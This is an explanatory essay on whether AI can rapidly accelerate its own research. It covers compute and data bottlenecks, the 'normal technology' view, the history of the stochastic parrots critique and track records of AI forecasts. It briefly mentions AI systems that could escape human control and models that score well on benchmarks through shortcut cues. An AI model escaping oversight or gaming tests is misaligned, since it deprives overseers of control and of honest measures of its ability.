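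### Experiments need computing power and data

AI researchers can think of new training methods without much computing power, but they need chips to test them. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other development work. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

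How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A larger workforce still speeds up progress if better researchers can choose tests more carefully or learn more from small ones, but extra researchers add almost nothing if every advance needs a fixed amount of testing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to find out which is true from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and computing and measure each team's progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

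A company with a fixed number of chips might be limited to small experiments and miss improvements that only appear at larger scale. One study found that better methods multiplied training efficiency by about 2.5 a year for the largest models but by only 1.5 for small ones. The company might also struggle to get more chips. The computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and such growth eventually runs into limits on money and electricity. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

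The reply is that computing power can also grow. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and these allow more experiments and larger models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to an extended version of their model, where it can help sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. The hardware loop is slower than the software loop because suppliers have to build data centers, power plants and chip factories. Davidson and Houlden also allow for the need to run experiments in their median r of 1.2.

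Data could run short too. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Patel largely agrees but thinks this makes automation easier. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026, using computing power that cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000. They found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Patel argues that AI researchers can do this work without being experts in any other field, so a system that can do AI research could do it too.

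His study covers the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. It is less informative about later stages, where companies use demonstrations by human experts and exercises with checkable answers. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering may give only a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the later stages, and suggest that AI systems could help design new exercises.

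### The slowest task limits the whole

If AI could do 90 percent of the work of a research project instantly, while people still did the other 10 percent at their usual speed, the project would go ten times as fast. Improving the AI further would not speed up the project until AI could do some of the remaining work. If AI did 99 percent of the work, the project could go at most a hundred times as fast.

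The same arithmetic applies to the software that researchers are trying to improve. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, eliminating the cost of one only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve some parts of training much faster than others, which would cause a "growth spurt" that ends once the slower-improving parts make up most of the cost. They expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of models.

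Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI still handles only short pieces of real research. Many forecasts extrapolate from METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Naam compared such extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The lengths in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, were more than 110 times either company's figure.

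A gap of that size might only cause a delay. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubled every three months, as it recently has for METR's test tasks, AI would close a 33-fold gap in about 15 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, AI's performance on real research will fall further behind its performance on the tests.

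Adding more AI systems may not remove the bottleneck either. In October, Naam questioned in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* whether many agents working in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable. Copies of a system can try many things at once, but they share its weaknesses. If none of them can tell which results matter, running more of them mainly produces more results for people to judge.

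Cindy Wu raised a related objection to Patel's argument that AI can practice research as it practices mathematics. Before a system can improve its score, she wrote on X, someone has to decide what to score. They must turn a vague goal into a test that the system cannot pass by cheating, which she called "most of the game of making AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Patel replied that good general measures already exist and that gains on narrow ones tend to spread to other tasks. Developers first built step-by-step reasoning models for high school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the same methods now help in many other fields. This is a strong answer for methods that people already recognize as useful, but it is less clear that AI systems could recognize, without human help, which of thousands of narrow improvements will spread.

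Another reply is that the amount of work left for people keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. In this model, an explosion requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient. It has to become capable of more tasks because the ones left to people would otherwise hold up research. It also has to do more work with the same chips, because a fixed number of them would otherwise be spread over more and more tasks.

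Karthik Tadepalli estimated both rates from recent data. Capability seemed to be growing fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency was almost exactly at the borderline. An explosion happened in 49 percent of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the data. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other parameters in the model combined. His result makes the slowest task look less like a permanent obstacle, but it doesn't justify confidence either way about whether an explosion will happen.

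### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that adoption, more than invention, determines how fast a technology changes the world. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread the same way, as people build products, organizations change their habits, and regulators and customers decide what to trust.

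In September 2026, Narayanan applied this view to a chart of how much of its research Anthropic had automated. He argued that AI could take over individual tasks without automating the whole research process, and that even automating the process would not guarantee faster progress, let alone an explosion. He cited software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

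Narayanan expects research to follow the same pattern. AI will do whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people will do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to describe. He also warns that progress may be slower than it feels. By most measures, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed. AI could make this worse, because researchers using similar models may end up with similar ideas. He sees an advantage in the human bottleneck, since it gives people regular chances to notice problems and keep control.

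The wider economy has changed little so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over three years. Imas, who now studies the economics of AI at Google DeepMind, calls the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential gains in what AI agents can do. But he does not conclude that change will always be gradual. He says large changes depend on agents learning to work together as well as becoming more skilled individually, and that past a certain point agents could make much larger companies possible.

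Patel agrees that AI is far from automating most jobs. He estimates that information technology makes up 1 percent of the economy and notes that well-defined coding tasks are only a small part of that. But he argues that AI companies can use a new system in their own research the day it is ready, without persuading customers or waiting for the rest of the economy. The comparison with electricity is therefore more convincing about AI's effects on the economy than about the speed of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in a narrow range of skills than in all of them. There might be breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while work that is harder to check changes slowly.

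### Does the dispute matter?

Noah Smith, an economist who published two of Naam's essays in his newsletter, *Noahpinion*, doubts that people should focus so much on an intelligence explosion. In November 2026, he wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he encountered was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He had come to think this was the wrong question. He had given a reason in his introduction to Naam's essay, which said the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. AI is already superhuman in many respects, and he expects it to become strongly superhuman in most or all of them. If he is right, steady progress leads to the same dangers, because a very capable system could help someone build a weapon, or escape human control, however long it took to develop.

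Speed still affects how well people can respond. Cunningham and colleagues expect a sudden acceleration to be harder on workers, who would have less time to find new jobs, and on governments, whose laws would fall behind. Such an acceleration could also turn a small lead into overwhelming power for one company or country. With steady progress, engineers might have a year or more to study the failures of one generation of AI before relying on the next. In an explosion, the next generation could be designing its own successor before they finished.

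## The stochastic parrots critique and how it entered the debate

People who argue about the strength of the feedback loop mostly agree that AI systems do useful research. Another group of critics disputes that language models think or understand at all. Their argument comes from linguistics and dates from 2020 and 2021, when few people besides researchers had used a language model. It was not originally about an intelligence explosion.

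### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) set out the theory behind the critique in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, their paper grew out of a long Twitter argument in 2018 and won an award at a leading conference. They objected to researchers and journalists who wrote that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, "understood" text.

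Bender and Koller separated form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as ink on a page, sounds, or characters in a computer file. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. They defined it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent (something a person wants to get across or get done by speaking) that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i.

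Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same whoever uses them, but a listener has to combine it with the situation and a guess about what the speaker has in mind. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to put a hand inside their coat.

Bender and Koller illustrated the problem with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

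O handles small talk well because the replies only have to be friendly and coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied only because A assumes that somebody meant it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but O can't help. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

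The story contains two separate claims. The first is that O doesn't understand the messages, which follows almost directly from the definition, since O has never encountered anything the words are about. The second is that O's ignorance will eventually show in what O writes. The philosopher John Searle had assumed the opposite in his thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions perfectly by following a rule book. Bender and Koller held that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test." Because this is a prediction about behavior, it matters far more to Good's argument than the claim about understanding.

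Bender and Koller also described two narrower cases. In the first, someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any of the programs do, and then asks it to run one. In the second, someone trains a model on English text and a separate set of unlabeled photographs, then asks how many of the dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller called these tests ridiculous and unfair, and used them to show that the training data lack the information needed to pass. They argued that children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers learn words best when an adult names something they are both looking at.

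The paper replies to objections that colleagues had raised over 18 months. One was that the world contains so much text that it must be enough to learn meaning from. Bender and Koller answered that people constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so O would need to memorize infinitely many replies. This assumes that O cannot learn general rules that cover new situations, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it can.

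Another objection was that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner that recognized such tests could learn some of what Java means. They counted this as partial access to the world beyond form, and made the same exception for models trained on text paired with images. Developers now train models on images and on the results of running code, so the 2020 argument covers only part of how a current model learns.

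They were less convincing about translation. They conceded that if programs learned to translate as well from unmatched texts in two languages as from matched ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that it might instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Critics can say the same about any task a machine succeeds at, and each time they do, a machine's lack of understanding becomes less useful for predicting what it will be able to do.

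### The case against ever larger models

Eight months later, Bender and three co-authors made this argument part of a much broader one in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), where they asked whether language models can be too big. Timnit Gebru had led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether." The fourth author, Angelina McMillan-Major, was at the University of Washington with Bender. Models were growing fast. BERT had 340 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, while Google's newest model, Switch-C, had about 1.6 trillion.

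"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the emissions and expense of this growth. It cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, had emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for an average person. Raising a translation score by 0.1 on a standard hundred-point scale could cost $150,000 in computing, which shut out researchers with less money. The people who suffer most from climate change also seldom benefit from the models. The paper asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

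The carbon figure was much too high. Google researchers, who had the records of the original work, later calculated that the search had emitted about 3 tons. The question of who is harmed and who benefits doesn't depend on that number, but the error weakened the paper's most striking evidence.

Developers trained these models largely on text from the internet, and Bender and colleagues argued that even a huge collection of such text was not representative. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls. Filtering could make the problem worse. The makers of one large collection discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, which removed some pages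 written by and for LGBTQ people.

Models pick up the prejudices in such text. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words, and GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. A model may also preserve attitudes that people have since abandoned, because retraining is expensive. Testing can't find every bias, since testers have to know in advance which groups to check, and the automated tools they use to detect abuse are biased too. Nobody knew exactly what the largest training datasets contained. Bender and colleagues called this "documentation debt" and proposed that developers gather only as much text as they could afford to document.

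Their next objection is the closest to the current argument about an intelligence explosion. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and researchers were working hard to measure how well such models did on tests of understanding. Bender and colleagues thought many of the scores were misleading. BERT had done remarkably well on one test of reasoning about arguments, but when other researchers altered the questions to remove giveaway words, it did no better than chance. If a model can "cheat its way through tests," a rising score doesn't show that anyone is getting closer to a machine that understands language. This is a serious caution for anyone who extrapolates from benchmarks, even if they reject the comparison to parrots.

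People make sense of language by imagining what the writer believes and wants, and they do this automatically, even when the writer is a stranger. They do the same with a fluent paragraph from a language model, and find a meaning that, in the authors' view, nobody put there. The authors wrote that a language model haphazardly joins bits of language it has seen before, guided by how likely they are to occur together but "without any reference to meaning." They called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning random but governed by probabilities.

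"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that people would trust text for which nobody was accountable. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper suggested that errors would be even harder to notice in longer fluent texts than in that short phrase. It also warned that extremists could fill message boards with generated posts to make recruits feel that many people shared their views. A footnote suggested distinguishing real communicative intent from its imitation by asking whether the system, or the organization running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

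"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the phrase only twice in its main text, not counting a heading. The second use describes language models "used as stochastic parrots" and contrasts this with speech recognition, where a model helps choose between possible transcriptions of something a person said. There, the phrase describes a way of using language models rather than everything they can do.

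That use was still unusual when they wrote the paper. In an interview in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled feeling "on thin ice" about this part of the argument in late 2020, because most people then used language models as components of larger systems, not to generate text. Two years later, millions of people were reading generated text every day, which made the warning about readers the paper's most farsighted passage.

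"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended planning projects more carefully, imagining in advance how they could fail, and consulting the people they might harm. It also raised the possibility of watermarking generated text so that others could detect it. It did not mention superintelligence or self-improving machines.

### Google and its two researchers

The paper became famous before it was published. In November 2020, managers at Google told Gebru to either withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. By then, Google had circulated a memo asking its researchers to "strike a positive tone" about its technology, according to the London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots*. Gebru refused to back down and left the company in December.

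Google says Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, told employees that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He said she had set conditions for staying, including learning who had reviewed the paper, and that Google had not met them and had accepted her decision to leave.

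Gebru says Google fired her. By her account, she asked for an explanation and a proper discussion, and offered to agree on a leaving date later if the company refused. Instead, she learned while on vacation that Google was accepting a resignation she says she never submitted, effective immediately. In its message, the company also objected to an email in which she had criticized its treatment of women and minorities.

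The two accounts agree that Gebru set conditions, that Google rejected them, and that Google chose the date of her departure. They differ on whether a conditional offer to leave counts as a resignation. The later correction of the carbon figure suggests that Google had some grounds to complain about the paper's quality. But the published version does discuss work on efficiency, and a mistaken estimate taken from another study is an ordinary reason to ask for a revision, not a withdrawal.

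Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021, reportedly because she had used scripts to search her email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. It fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity at Google and about Gebru's firing.

The dispute brought the paper an audience few conference papers reach. *MIT Technology Review* published a summary of it on 4 December 2020, three months before the conference. By 2025 other researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times.

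### How the phrase became a verdict on intelligence

For the first two years, most coverage was about Google, bias and costs. Bender's dated list of articles on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page has no English headline containing "stochastic parrot" until November 2023, when *The New Yorker* ran a sketchbook piece titled "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?" Northeastern University's *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an account of a lecture and interview from January 2022, still focuses on carbon emissions, bias, and languages with little training text. Bender's list for June 2022 includes articles about whether a machine could have feelings, published after a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

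OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four days later, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." He was jokingly accepting the term as a description but not as a criticism. If people also produce words by predicting what comes next, being a stochastic parrot doesn't rule out being intelligent.

Bender told her interviewers in 2024 that Altman was belittling what it is to be human so that he could make bigger claims for his products. She also argued, as a linguist, that people always experience language as form and meaning together, whereas a language model's training data consist of sequences of letters. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, she granted that people take ideas and phrases from one another but denied that this makes them parrots. The question of how people know they aren't parrots came up often enough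 that Bender (2025) put it on a lecture slide, just before a definition of dehumanization.

Altman's joke doesn't address the octopus argument, which is about what words are connected to, not how a speaker picks the next one. But it does expose a weakness in how people use the phrase "stochastic parrot". A description of neurons firing wouldn't mention meaning either, so describing a mechanism without mentioning meaning can't by itself show that the mechanism is unintelligent. That conclusion also requires Bender and Koller's further claim that prediction without contact with the world eventually fails.

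In March 2023, the journalist Elizabeth Weil retold the octopus story to a general audience in a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter began by saying that extensive research had shown AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, and the first work it cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

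The paper is good evidence that language models carry risks, but its four authors had denied that the models understood anything, let alone that they competed with human intelligence. On 31 March, they published a reply to the letter on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had raised themselves. But they rejected its premise that the danger came from "powerful digital minds," which they called imaginary. They wrote that the harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems, and they named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to require companies to disclose what they had built, how they had trained it, and when people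 were looking at its output.

Both the paper's opponents and its own authors turned it into a position on the future of AI. In 2021 the paper described the models of the day and the harms they caused. When its authors later called digital minds imaginary, they also took a side on whether such minds were worth preparing for. Their point about responsibility doesn't depend on digital minds being imaginary, because a company would be just as answerable for a superintelligent system as for a chatbot that repeats slurs.

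By January 2024, the phrase "stochastic parrot" had almost lost its original connection to concerns about bias and energy use. That month the American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT," "LLM" and "hallucination." A description of the vote in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* explains that AI skeptics use the term to point out that language models can't understand language, but doesn't mention either concern. In 2025 the Computer History Museum in California staged a debate on whether chatbots really understand, and titled its page on the event *Parrots vs. Sparks*. The debaters were Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a 2023 paper that described "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

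The authors were partly responsible for the change, since they put a vivid phrase and a parrot emoji in the title of a paper that was mostly about other things. Bender later said the verb "to parrot," meaning to repeat without understanding, was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, because real parrots undoubtedly have some kind of inner life. When her interviewer objected that language models produce new sentences instead of repeating old ones, she replied that this is what "stochastic" means. The output follows the probabilities in the training data without copying it word for word.

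Bender also disliked how the phrase came to be used as an insult. She said that people who identified with AI took it as an attack and then began using it against other people. She considers it a plain description of a language model but dehumanizing when applied to a person.

### The clarifications of 2026

In 2026 Mitchell and Bender each published an article about what the phrase does and doesn't mean. In "No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot," Mitchell explained that the 2021 paper had described language models, not "AI." People now use the two terms almost interchangeably, but AI also includes chess programs and image classifiers, and agents rely on other tools as well as a language model. Someone who says that AI can't speed up AI research because it is only a stochastic parrot is therefore making a claim that the 2021 paper did not make. According to a line quoted in *Hunting Undead Stochastic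 Parrots*, the phrase was meant to name the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language.

In "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions," Bender wrote that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not a hypothesis. On this view, people who announce that a new model has refuted it are misreading it, because she and her coauthors had not predicted which tasks a language model would fail. She was trying to help people see what these systems are, and she was astonished that so many rely on synthetic text for important decisions.

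This is a fair account of the phrase, but some of what Bender and her colleagues have written is still open to challenge. Their description could be inaccurate, and researchers can investigate what happens inside a language model to see whether it works "without any reference to meaning." The 2021 paper also stated that "no actual language understanding is taking place" and cited experiments as evidence, and the 2020 paper predicted that models would fail a sensitive enough test. If the phrase makes no prediction about what models can do, it gives no reason to expect their progress to stop. A skeptic about an intelligence explosion has to find that reason in the prediction about the octopus or in the economics of research.

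Sympathetic readers also have trouble with the wording. In October 2026 the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio went through the defining passage sentence by sentence and admitted that he was increasingly confused about the difference between the paper's claims and other people's claims about them (Salvaggio, 2026). The authors had written that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world, or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio largely accepts the claim about intent. He argues that the training data are full of people sharing their thoughts but preserve only the surface of this, so training on them does not give a model communicative intent.

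Salvaggio finds the claim about readers the hardest to accept. Companies now adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, so an imagined reader does shape the text, even if he doubts that the model imagines anything. This was not yet standard practice in 2021, so the paper could hardly have allowed for it. He defines a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text without informed intention and operates without accountability. This definition keeps the paper's point about accountability but drops most of its theory of meaning.

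Bender has extended her criticism from the word "understand" to the rest of the vocabulary used to describe AI. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise writers to describe AI systems by what people build and use them to do, and to treat people, not systems, as the ones who act. Under that rule, "AI is improving itself" would become something like "the company is using its models to automate the development of new models." The rewording makes it clearer who is responsible but leaves open how fast the new models arrive, which is a question of measurement.

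## The view that this is an old prophecy repeated

Some skeptics focus more on the people making the forecasts than on the machines. They complain that the predicted date of the singularity keeps getting later, that belief in it works like a religion, and that the prediction helps companies sell AI. The complaint about dates fits predictions from before about 2012 fairly well, but forecasters' recent mistakes have mostly been to expect progress later than it came.

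### Kelly's argument about the curve

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known version of the complaint about dates in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog, The Technium. He was criticizing Kurzweil's charts. On ordinary axes, an exponential curve looks flat for most of its length and nearly vertical at the right-hand edge, which is just where the chart stops. If something doubles every year, its value ten years ago is always about a thousandth of its value today, so charts that end in 1900, 2000 and 2100 look identical when each is scaled to fit the page. An observer at any point on the curve sees an explosion just ahead, so Kelly called the singularity a mirage that moves with the viewer.

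Kelly also used one of Kurzweil's charts, which plots the shrinking intervals between major events in evolution and technology. The data stopped about 30 years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum continued the line, it showed the singularity happening in 2006. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension invalid because the chart's time axis is logarithmic, and nobody can continue a line on such an axis past the present. But he accepted that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere. He argued that later doublings matter more. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later the same three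 doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million, and the world changed. This is a good answer, but it means that predicting a date requires deciding how much computing power would transform the world, as well as extending the curve. The level Kurzweil chose for 2045 was largely arbitrary.

Kelly's argument also applies only to exponential growth. DavidSJ, commenting on *The Singularity Is Always Near* on Hacker News, pointed out that mathematical models of the singularity usually assume faster-than-exponential growth. A hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a particular date, which is the same for every observer. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) illustrates this with von Foerster's population formula. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Under the formula, the doubling time would have shrunk to five years by 2016 and to six months by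 late 2025.

Checking whether the doubling times are getting shorter is therefore a way to tell whether the singularity is a mirage of the kind Kelly described. But shrinking doubling times don't guarantee an explosion, as the population forecast showed.

Kelly further objected that people assume they are clever enough to build a mind that can build a still cleverer one. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but can't build any mind at all, and humans might be able to copy their own intelligence without being able to exceed it. He also thought that nobody would notice the transition while living through it, just as the first people to speak would not have felt that anything unusual was happening. If he was right about that, the absence of a dramatic break is only weak evidence that a singularity hasn't begun.

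### Religion and salesmanship

Kelly was not the first to compare the singularity with the Rapture, when, in some Christian teaching, Jesus returns and lifts believers into heaven without their dying. In Kurzweil's version, people who live long enough to reach the singularity can become immortal by having their bodies repaired or their minds copied. Both events are also always predicted to come soon. The resemblance is strong for Kurzweil but weak for many others. I. J. Good thought the machines might exterminate humanity, and the researchers who warned of an explosion in September 2026 did not promise eternal life.

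Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more detailed argument in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these hold that technology should radically improve human beings or fill the universe with future minds. Gebru and Torres traced the movements' ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that these ideas explain why companies are trying to build AI that can do everything. They also made the engineering argument that nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose. That argument doesn't depend on the movements' history, and the history by itself doesn't show whether AI can speed up AI research. The grouping also puts people who want to build superintelligence quickly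 together with people who want to prevent it from being built.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat the prediction mainly as marketing. They call "AI" a sales term for various kinds of automation. They argue that people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction both tell the public that the machines are immensely powerful and inevitable, which suits the companies and draws attention away from present harms. This explains why an executive might publicize a danger in his own product. But if praise and warnings both count as advertising, it is hard to see what a company could publish that would count against the theory. The theory also fits some forecasters badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his wealth.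 He and his colleagues now want the industry to pause.

Sam Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" shows how hard it is to separate a forecast from a sales pitch. Altman wrote "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" less than three months after OpenAI announced that it was raising up to $40 billion. Much of the essay is too vague to test. He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, which is Kelly's argument used to reassure readers. But he also expected systems that could produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and such systems did arrive in mathematics that year.

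Elon Musk's statements are better evidence for the skeptics. In January 2026 he wrote on X that "We have entered the Singularity" and called 2026 the year of it. That same week his company xAI announced it had raised $20 billion. He didn't define "Singularity", so nobody can show that he was wrong. His dated forecasts are easier to judge. In 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025, and at Davos in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. The 2020 and 2024 forecasts both expired without such a system.

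### What 95 dated predictions show

Finding out whether Musk's record is typical requires collecting predictions systematically, including forgotten ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI, 62 of them from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other amateurs. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

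The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a later paper based on the same data, reported a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding the few dates after 2100. The predictions also showed no sign of converging over time.

The most common prediction put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. It came from 21 of the experts (34 percent) and 13 of the non-experts (39 percent). A forecast of about twenty years makes the subject seem urgent, but the forecaster's career will probably be over before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala considered the pattern only weak evidence that experts favor this range, since most experts chose other ranges. They were more troubled that the non-experts' predictions had almost the same distribution,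 which suggested that the experts' knowledge wasn't helping them.

The database also contained 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them from before the 1980s, and these showed the same pattern. They were all bound to be failures because human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so they don't show that the others will fail too. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a prediction of "in twenty years" was too early if made before 2010 and too late if made after. The habit of predicting "twenty years" therefore gives no information about when human-level AI will arrive, but it isn't evidence that it never will.

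The same data allowed a test of the religion charge. In 2007 Kelly proposed what he called the Maes–Garreau law, named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau, which holds that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17 percent would fall in that window by chance if the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each expected death, so the data did not support the law in this strict form.

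A looser version of the claim, that most forecasters expect to live to see the event, may well be true, but it wouldn't reveal much about their hopes. A 45-year-old who names a date twenty years ahead will probably expect to be alive then, whatever the reason for choosing that date.

Armstrong and Sotala thought the experts did badly because they had almost no feedback to learn from. People become good judges when they make similar judgments repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster gets this feedback daily, but someone who made a prediction in 1970 about when human-level AI would arrive might not learn in their lifetime whether it was right.

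### How Kurzweil's forecasts scored

Kurzweil made many short-term predictions as well as his famous long-term ones, so people can check his record. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted what the world would be like in 2009, ten years ahead. Armstrong and colleagues broke this description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgments in all. Another group of 34 volunteers later judged 105 statements about 2019 from the same book.

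| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Impossible to decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 42 percent were true or weakly true, which is respectable because many of them were quite specific. For 2019 the share fell to 24 percent. He did worst on virtual reality. For example, he expected that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. He did well on privacy, where he foresaw both strong encryption and databases that recorded almost everything a person did.

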